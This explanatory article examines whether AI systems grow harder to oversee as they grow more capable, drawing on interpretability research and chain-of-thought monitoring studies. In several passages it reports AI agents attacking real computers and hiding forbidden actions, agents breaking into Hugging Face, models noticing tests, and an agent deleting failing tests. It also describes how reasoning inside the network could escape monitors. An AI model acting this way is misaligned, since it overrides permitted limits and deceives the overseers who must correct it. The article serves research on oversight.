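# The trade-off between AI capability and human oversight

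## What capability, oversight and verifiability mean

The trade-off between AI capability and human oversight is the idea that AI systems become harder for people to understand, check and stop as they become more useful. People mean different things by it. An engineer may mean that a strong system and a transparent one need different designs. A safety researcher may mean that models are getting harder to oversee from year to year, and a hospital manager may mean that staff no longer read the reports AI drafts. How far any of this is true matters for how governments regulate AI and for who pays when it causes harm.

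The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress in capability has outpaced several of the practices for overseeing the most advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the systems.

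### An early statement of the worry

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960), when the machines at issue played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a learning program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build. But he argued that the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, and that criticism would then come too late to prevent anything.

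Wiener argued that human control can fail through lack of information as well as lack of speed. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. The operator may have a working off-switch but not know when to use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. The owner had enough time to act but lacked the relevant facts. Wiener concluded that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". Researchers now use the term alignment for getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

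### How current systems work

Wiener's checkers programs weighed a list of factors that a person had chosen, such as the mobility of the pieces. Today's systems also learn the factors themselves. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, which leads the network to develop its own internal patterns for representing data. Engineers don't write these patterns down, so they can't simply look them up.

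In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. Later they use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. Some rewards reflect human preferences. Others depend on whether the answer is correct, a method that suits mathematics and computer code. Checking outputs is therefore part of building capability as well as overseeing it.

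Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps them with hard problems and, as a side effect, gives people something to read. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser and a memory store, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Its user may see only the result of dozens of actions, whereas a chatbot's user sees each reply before acting on it.

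### Capability and human oversight

Capability is how well and how fast an AI system performs tasks, and how wide a range of tasks it can perform. These do not always improve together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities as "jagged" because the same system can excel on a difficult test and fail at something basic. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a system that answers a hard question well will also answer an easy one correctly.

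Human oversight is people's ability to audit an AI system before use, monitor it during use, intervene, and investigate afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), defines it more narrowly as the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties, whether in a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions or its messages to other systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), also requires that particular people be responsible for monitoring the system and intervening when necessary, and it measures success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A hospital that detected every error its AI system made but corrected none would have good oversight under the narrower definition but not under this one.

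Gaube and colleagues consider a tool that flags bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient exercises real-time oversight. Someone also has to monitor results across many patients and retrain or restrict the tool if its accuracy drifts, which they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal and contractual duties. The radiologist is badly placed to do the other two jobs, since a slow decline in accuracy may not be visible in any single scan.

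The framework also sets out what these people need in order to succeed. The relevant signs must reach the overseer, who must notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would address the risk without unacceptable downsides. If any of these conditions is missing, oversight can fail. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed scheme can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes a case from armed conflict in which officers approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified anyone.

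Interpretability and monitorability each cover part of oversight, but neither includes the power to stop what a system is doing. Interpretability is how far people can explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

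### Checking an output, a process and a system

Verifiability is how reliably and easily someone can establish that an output is correct or that a system meets a stated requirement. Ease belongs in the definition because a check that takes longer than the original task saves no work.

Some outputs can be checked directly. If a system reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it, without knowing how the system found them. Most professional work is harder to check. If an agent reports that it has searched a company's contracts and found no clause that limits liability, the client must either repeat the search or check the process, such as which files the agent opened, what it looked for and how it handled scanned pages. To judge whether the agent will behave well next year, on contracts that nobody has drafted yet, the client needs evidence about the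 system as a whole, from tests across many situations or from study of its internal workings.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. A program can pass its tests because the agent that wrote it tailored it to them. An agent with a clean log might still act differently if given wider permissions. Whole systems are especially hard to check because their performance in tests before release does not reliably predict their usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". The report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes the tests even less reliable.

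### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, System A solves 70 of 100 tasks, and a user can check 90% of its solutions. System B solves 90 of the same tasks, but the user can check only 60% of its solutions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 70 | 90 |
| Share the user can check | 90% | 60% |
| Verified solutions | 63 | 54 |
| Correct but unverified solutions | 7 | 36 |

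System B's capability is 20 tasks higher than System A's, but its verified output is 9 tasks lower. To match System A's verified output of 63 tasks, System B would need a checkable share of 70% across its 90 tasks.

Whether System B is the worse tool depends on what users do with answers they can't check. Suppose that both systems answer all 100 tasks and that the user can check wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. System A gives 30 wrong answers, of which the user catches 27 and misses 3. System B gives only 10, but the user catches 6 and misses 4. A user who accepts every answer that no check has refuted receives 73 answers from System A, 3 of them wrong, and 94 from System B, 4 of them wrong. The error rate is about 4% for both, and System B delivers far more answers. A user who accepts only verified answers discards 7 good solutions from System A and 36 from System B, so in this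 example the more capable system gives users a stronger reason to stop requiring verification. Where a single missed error could kill someone, System A may still be the better choice because the user misses 3 errors rather than 4.

### Three claims behind one phrase

Verified output could fall in this way for different reasons, and the phrase "trade-off" covers them all. Winter (2026) says in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that advances in AI capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Depending on the cause, meeting that demand might require a developer to accept a weaker model, put more research into oversight, or just pay for reviews it could already carry out.

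The frontier claim is that, at a given state of technology, a designer must give up some capability to gain oversight. If we plot every system that engineers could build with present methods and a fixed budget, with capability on one axis and oversight on the other, the frontier is the outer edge of the points. It consists of the systems that nobody could improve on one axis without losing on the other, which economists call a Pareto frontier. Let F(c) be the best oversight available in any buildable system whose capability is at least c. F can never rise as c rises, because a higher requirement only rules systems out, but it could stay flat. The frontier claim is that F falls noticeably in the range where developers want to build. Wiener put forward an extreme version by analogy with slavery, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", though he offered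 no measurement.

To measure a frontier, researchers hold the technology fixed and vary the design. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports such an experiment on models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. Cutting the number of nonzero weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, which is a move along the frontier. When the researchers held that number fixed and enlarged the model, both interpretability and capability improved, so the frontier had shifted outward. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this kind of training needs substantially more computing power than ordinary training, and that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

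Comparisons among existing models are weaker evidence. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak and variable relation between capability and the monitorability of written reasoning. On mathematics, the two rose together in one small model and moved in opposite directions in another. This is evidence against a simple law connecting them, but it doesn't show where the frontier is, since models that nobody tuned for monitorability may lie well inside it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models directly for monitorability. For the frontier claim, the key figure in such work is how much task performance the models lose in exchange for the gain.

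The erosion claim is that oversight declines over time as models improve. It concerns the systems that developers build, so it could hold even while the frontier moved outward, if developers used more than the whole gain to increase capability. Testing it requires repeating the same measurement on successive models. In May 2026 the case was largely a forecast. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts, a literature review and their own analysis to identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. They stressed that present methods depend on facts that could change, such as models reasoning in readable text. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises that work, also judged that existing techniques largely worked well on the systems of the day. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) published measurements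 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

Newer models may also differ from older ones in training and design, so a trend like this does not show that capability alone is the cause. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring arrangement, in which one advanced agent reviews the actions and reasoning of another. Progress can therefore improve both the monitor and the system it monitors, and only measurement can show which improves more.

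The neglect claim is that users and firms choose to drop oversight because it slows them down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies that use AI to do AI research, provides terms for discussing this claim. It distinguishes between oversight capacity (the expertise, labour and tools available), the oversight an organisation achieves, and the oversight its activities demand. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight. Automation could narrow the gap, for instance by freeing researchers to review or by producing detailed logs. It could also widen the gap by generating more work to review while companies employ fewer people to do so. Achieved oversight can shrink even as capacity grows, if a firm decides that reviewing costs too much.

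So far, the claim that firms neglect oversight rests more on argument than on records of what firms do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to work covertly against their developers. The reviewers object that the argument assumes adequate human oversight. They argue that commercial incentives favour weaker oversight, that growing trust reduces scrutiny, and that companies may loosen the permission requirements for agents to move faster. These pressures are plausible, but identifying them does not show how often firms weaken oversight in response.

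Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers divide their time, what agents have permission to do, how often companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, and how many errors later turn up in work that had passed review. A drop in reviewing time would be ambiguous on its own, since better tools or more reliable systems could explain it. There would be much more reason for concern if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased. When they wrote, in March 2026, little data of this kind existed, and it was unclear how often errors introduced by AI escaped human review.

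## Whether accurate models must be hard to interpret

The frontier claim is older than language models. Statisticians argued over a version of it for models that predicted a single number, such as a patient's risk of dying, from a table of facts about each case.

### Predictions from tables of data

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Leo Breiman divided his fellow statisticians into two camps. Most assumed a simple equation for how their data arose and estimated its terms, so that readers could see how much each factor mattered. A minority treated the process as unknown and looked for the procedure that best predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the minority. He compared the decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, with the random forest, which pools the votes of many trees. He gave the single tree top marks for interpretability and the forest an F, but the forest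 predicted much better. He concluded that simple, readable functions do not generally make the most accurate predictors.

But accuracy on past cases can hide a dangerous mistake. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model, a list of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have withdrawn the care that made these patients appear low-risk. The most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same records, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell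 what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few terms for pairs of factors. Doctors can look at the asthma curve, see that it is wrong and correct it. The model predicted about as well as the best opaque methods the team tried.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. She found that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules, using only age and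 past crimes, was as accurate. The long form is also harder to check. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

Interpretability can raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

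Later comparisons mostly support her on tabular data. In "Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?" (2022), Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues tested methods on 45 datasets and found that tree-based methods beat neural networks on medium-sized tables. That weakens the case for neural networks on such data, but the winning models combine many trees and are also hard to interpret. In "Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off" (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested the question more directly. They compared seven additive models, the family that includes Caruana's, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

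Rudin's argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it depends on data with meaningful columns. A language model receives a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single token carries little of a passage's meaning. The network has to construct its own features, and people can't read them. Rudin grants that neural networks bring major gains in computer vision, where the input is raw pixels, although she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. There is also no three-rule model that can write software. It is still unclear whether engineers can make a language model's own features readable, and what they would have to give up to do so.

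### Cutting a language model down to a circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measured how much capability a model loses when it is made easier to interpret. A transformer is the kind of neural network that most language models use. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections, and many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The researchers reasoned that if each neuron had only a few connections, the network would be less able to spread a concept across many places.

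They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They measured capability by pretraining loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

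To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of components that could still reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They froze every discarded component at its average activity over the training data, so it carried no information about the current example. The remaining components form a circuit, whose size is the number of nonzero weights connecting them. The interpretability score is the average circuit size over the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

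At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense ones. The circuits still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything else, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact.

The clearest circuit closes a string in Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double. It has 12 components and 9 connections:

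1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, and the sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

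A person can follow this from beginning to end. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and the other two were messier. One of those two decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. Predicting an error nobody had yet seen is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But the components of this circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, with over 1,200 more among parts the diagram left out. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the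 task in advance.

When the researchers enlarged the network but kept its number of nonzero weights fixed, the trade-off between loss and circuit size improved. The same number of connections can be arranged in more ways in a larger network, and each neuron has fewer of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents this improvement as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable.

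That hopeful reading is hard to sustain for now, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. A developer with a fixed budget who wanted this kind of interpretability would have to settle for a model that a rival could build for a hundredth of the money or less. The researchers thought their sparse models were unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they ruled out training the most advanced systems this way. They also struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, though they hoped to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion weights.

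Their alternative is to use a sparse model to help interpret a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team called these results preliminary and said capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, savings in computing power will not remove the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

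Rudin had warned that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy falls. OpenAI's experiment differs somewhat, since its models learned under the constraint from the start, but her point still limits what we can conclude from the curve. The curve covers one way of making networks readable, and another method might do it with less loss of capability.

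### Whether the circuit describes the model

Rudin also criticized the practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. An explanation that agrees with the model's predictions 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even one that matches every prediction can misstate how the model reached them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The difference matters to a defendant who wants to contest a score, with or without a legal right to an explanation.

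A pruned circuit is open to the same objection, because it is also a smaller model standing in for a larger one. Pruning searches an enormous number of subsets of the full model for one that gives the right answers, but that subset may not reach them the way the full model does. Suppose the task is to complete "When Rita was at the shop, Leo called" with "her" or "him". One circuit might match the pronoun to the first name, while another might pick the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. If every example pairs a man with a woman, both circuits give the same answers. In tests on a small sparse model, pruning often returned a circuit of the second kind, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method.

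Pruning also found circuits for nonsense tasks. When the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, it produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 components compared with about 10 for the genuine pronoun task. These failures are more a problem with the pruning method than with sparse training, since sparse models still usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. But they mean that a smaller circuit doesn't by itself show better understanding. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that freezing components at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

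Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They asked when each single weight matters, across the whole range of text that a model trained on. First they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short descriptions of those places, in the form of small computer programs, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The authors scored each description by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applied:

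recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − normal loss)

They also computed an opposite score, which is the same quantity with the weight kept only where the description did *not* apply. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an opposite score near 0. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and keeping it only where the description applies gives 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.3403, the opposite score is 0.25. That description would just pass, since they required a recovery of at least 0.75 and an opposite score of at most 0.25. They also rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text, then retested the remaining descriptions on ten fresh samples.

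| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share a design and a training set. In that pair, the sparse model's rate was about six times the dense model's. The first column shows how misleading apparent descriptions can be, since more than a tenth of the weights in the dense models seemed to have a simple description that then failed on new text.

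These results support the view that sparse training changes the model itself, rather than only making it easier to prune. But a full explanation is still a long way off, since even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some of those weights may have a clear role that the short programs couldn't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Even the descriptions that passed only specify when a weight matters, not what it computes.

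### Readable neurons in ordinary models

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued in late 2026 that a dense network could be readable in larger units even if its individual weights are not. If Goodfire is right, developers may have been giving up accuracy for interpretability they already had.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, revisits InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. The people who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to network design, keeping the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep networks learn, so in this case capability and interpretability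 increased together. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with published weights, have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of the activity at any moment. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a rough idea of the subject would often be enough to rule out random text. In a harder test, replacing the neuron's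 real activity with predicted activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a compatible view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related ideas. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

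If these findings hold up, the sparse-model curve overstates how much performance is lost by making a model readable. However, naming a model's parts still falls far short of explaining its behaviour, just as a list of what every employee does would not explain how a company reached a decision. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour, which is often what an overseer most wants to catch. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) thinks that at least some of the work should transfer to the leading companies' own models, but notes that outsiders cannot tell because those designs are not public.

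### Anthropic's turn from complete explanation

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025).

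Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. The team also worried that written reasoning, the other main way to understand a model, would reveal less as models did more of their thinking without writing it down.

The tools now favoured work differently from circuit analysis. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another's internal activity into text, and a second to rebuild the activity from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction requires the text to carry more information about the activity. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation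 as a test but its output did not mention this.

Rudin distrusted this kind of explanation, in which one opaque model describes another. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward a true or even readable description, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey also does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

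Anthropic's decision is a judgement about how best to use research time, not a measurement of the trade-off. It is consistent with a steep trade-off when interpretability means a complete account of the model, since a company that could easily get such an account of its best model would have little reason to put the goal aside. For narrower questions, the trade-off may be much milder. A tool that reads an ordinary dense model needs no change to how that model is trained, so the developer keeps the capability but has to spend computing power and research time. The tool's readings are less certain than an explanation of the quotation-mark circuit, where a person can follow every connection, so someone still has to verify each one.

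## Written reasoning and reasoning inside the network

Overseers can read a model's written reasoning directly, whereas they need interpretability tools to translate the network's internal activity. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues ranked written reasoning as the most informative signal that monitors currently have. But developers didn't introduce it to help overseers, and it could lose its value if models can work as well without it.

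### Why models write out their steps

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the network runs once from its first layer to its last, which researchers call a forward pass. Every layer works on the results of the layers before it, so the number of layers, or depth, limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. Wider layers do more calculations at once, but this helps little when each step needs the result of the previous one, as when a chess player works out a long line of moves.

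*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from rival companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains how writing gets around this limit. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get from the last layer back to the first only when the model writes a token, which becomes input to the next pass. The text therefore works as a memory for intermediate results, like the notes a person makes during long division.

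Suppose a network has L layers and each layer performs one step. If the model answers immediately, the longest possible chain of steps is L. If it first writes n tokens, the chain can be as long as L × (n + 1). To solve a problem with S steps that must happen in order, the model therefore has to write at least S/L − 1 tokens. For a problem of 5,000 steps, a model with 100 layers needs at least 49 tokens, while a model with 200 layers needs at least 24. Real models usually need more because they don't use every layer well, but a model that can do more in one pass still has to write less.

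### A record that nobody planned

Written reasoning became useful to overseers because developers using reinforcement learning mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. A model will lose reward for announcing in its answer that it intends to cheat, but not for writing the same words in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. Developers have also used written reasoning to find faults in their own tests, such as cases where a model had realised that it was being tested.

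OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) concluded that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. Investigators relied heavily on reading the reasoning of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that this was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026).

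Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal a plan in writing. It may be unable to carry out the plan without notes, or it may tend to write notes whether it needs them or not. An overseer who finds nothing suspicious in the text can draw a much stronger conclusion in the first case. If a harmful plan needs long reasoning, some of that reasoning has to pass through the text. A model may work out a simpler plan entirely inside the network, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that it had no such plan.

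Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, overseers may miss a harmful plan. The text might include only the innocent part, or the model might use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think private meanings are unlikely by default, because pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words as people do. They are less sure that the worst harms require difficult reasoning. As companies give agents more authority, a single unconsidered action could do serious damage.

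### Faithful records and useful ones

A record is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is useful for monitoring if a reader can use it to detect what they are looking for. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will delete the tests its program fails, but invents an account of how it found them. The record is partly unfaithful, yet it tells a supervisor enough to stop the agent. A record can also be faithful but not useful, for example when a model accurately describes a subtle mistake that the reader doesn't recognise.

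In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something close to the second situation. They asked models to check 200 pieces of code for security flaws. In one model, they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The result is modest evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the computation.

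A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the reasoning. Human reviewers had marked 34 analyses incorrect, but the jury marked only 4 of those incorrect, even though it saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model, the jury's labels matched the human ones 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. The jury unanimously accepted one analysis which claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw didn't exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

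In a second study, Li and colleagues added hints that appealed to authority and tested whether a monitor could detect which answers had changed. The monitor succeeded, but so did a simple rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning text was faithful, or even that the monitor needed it. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed.

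What overseers can read also depends on what companies release, which may be a summary instead of the raw text. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind, which a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Their experiments used raw text, so they did not measure how much summaries impair monitoring.

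### What could weaken the record

A model that can do more reasoning in each pass has less need to write it down. UK AISI measures this ability by giving models mathematics problems and allowing no written working. It rates each problem by how long a student who is good at competition mathematics would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the tests had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

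Developers can also increase depth by changing a model's architecture. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the signal passes through some layers several times before the model writes a token. If a 100-layer network runs a block of 20 layers six times instead of once, its depth per token rises from 100 to 200 without adding weights. The intermediate results of each loop are lists of numbers, not words. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the design appeals commercially because a smaller and cheaper model can perform better. With enough loops, a model might need no written notes. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese" when the model thinks in a form that people cannot read.

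The third danger comes from training. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers greatly scale up training that rewards only correct results, nothing in that training keeps the model's written reasoning in clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks tidy or inoffensive may be worse, because the model may learn to produce such text whatever it is computing. Grading only the answers doesn't completely remove this risk, because the same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training one can change the other.

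Despite these concerns, grading the written reasoning may sometimes be justified. It might teach models to reason more safely, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. If monitorability falls during training, they suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the raw reasoning. Showing it would let users report problems that developers had missed, but it would also give companies a reason to make the text look respectable, which could ruin it as evidence.

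### What experts expected in May 2026

The 25 experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* worked for AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. The report divides oversight according to where an overseer can look, and UK AISI lists four places:

| Where overseers look | Why it helps now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | Researchers can interpret some of the patterns inside models | Models may develop concepts that people don't share |
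| Written reasoning | Models often reason in readable text | Models may do more of their reasoning inside the network |
| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious from a log | Tasks may become too complex for people to judge from actions alone |
| Messages between agents | Agents communicate in text | Agents may exchange lists of numbers instead |

The report describes more than twenty threats, which vary in likelihood and severity. Taylor and colleagues call a threat "likely" if they see a 55–75% chance that it will reach the stated severity before AI can do all AI research by itself. They are unsure about any particular threat but conclude that oversight as a whole will probably get worse unless someone intervenes. They also warn that losses could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved.

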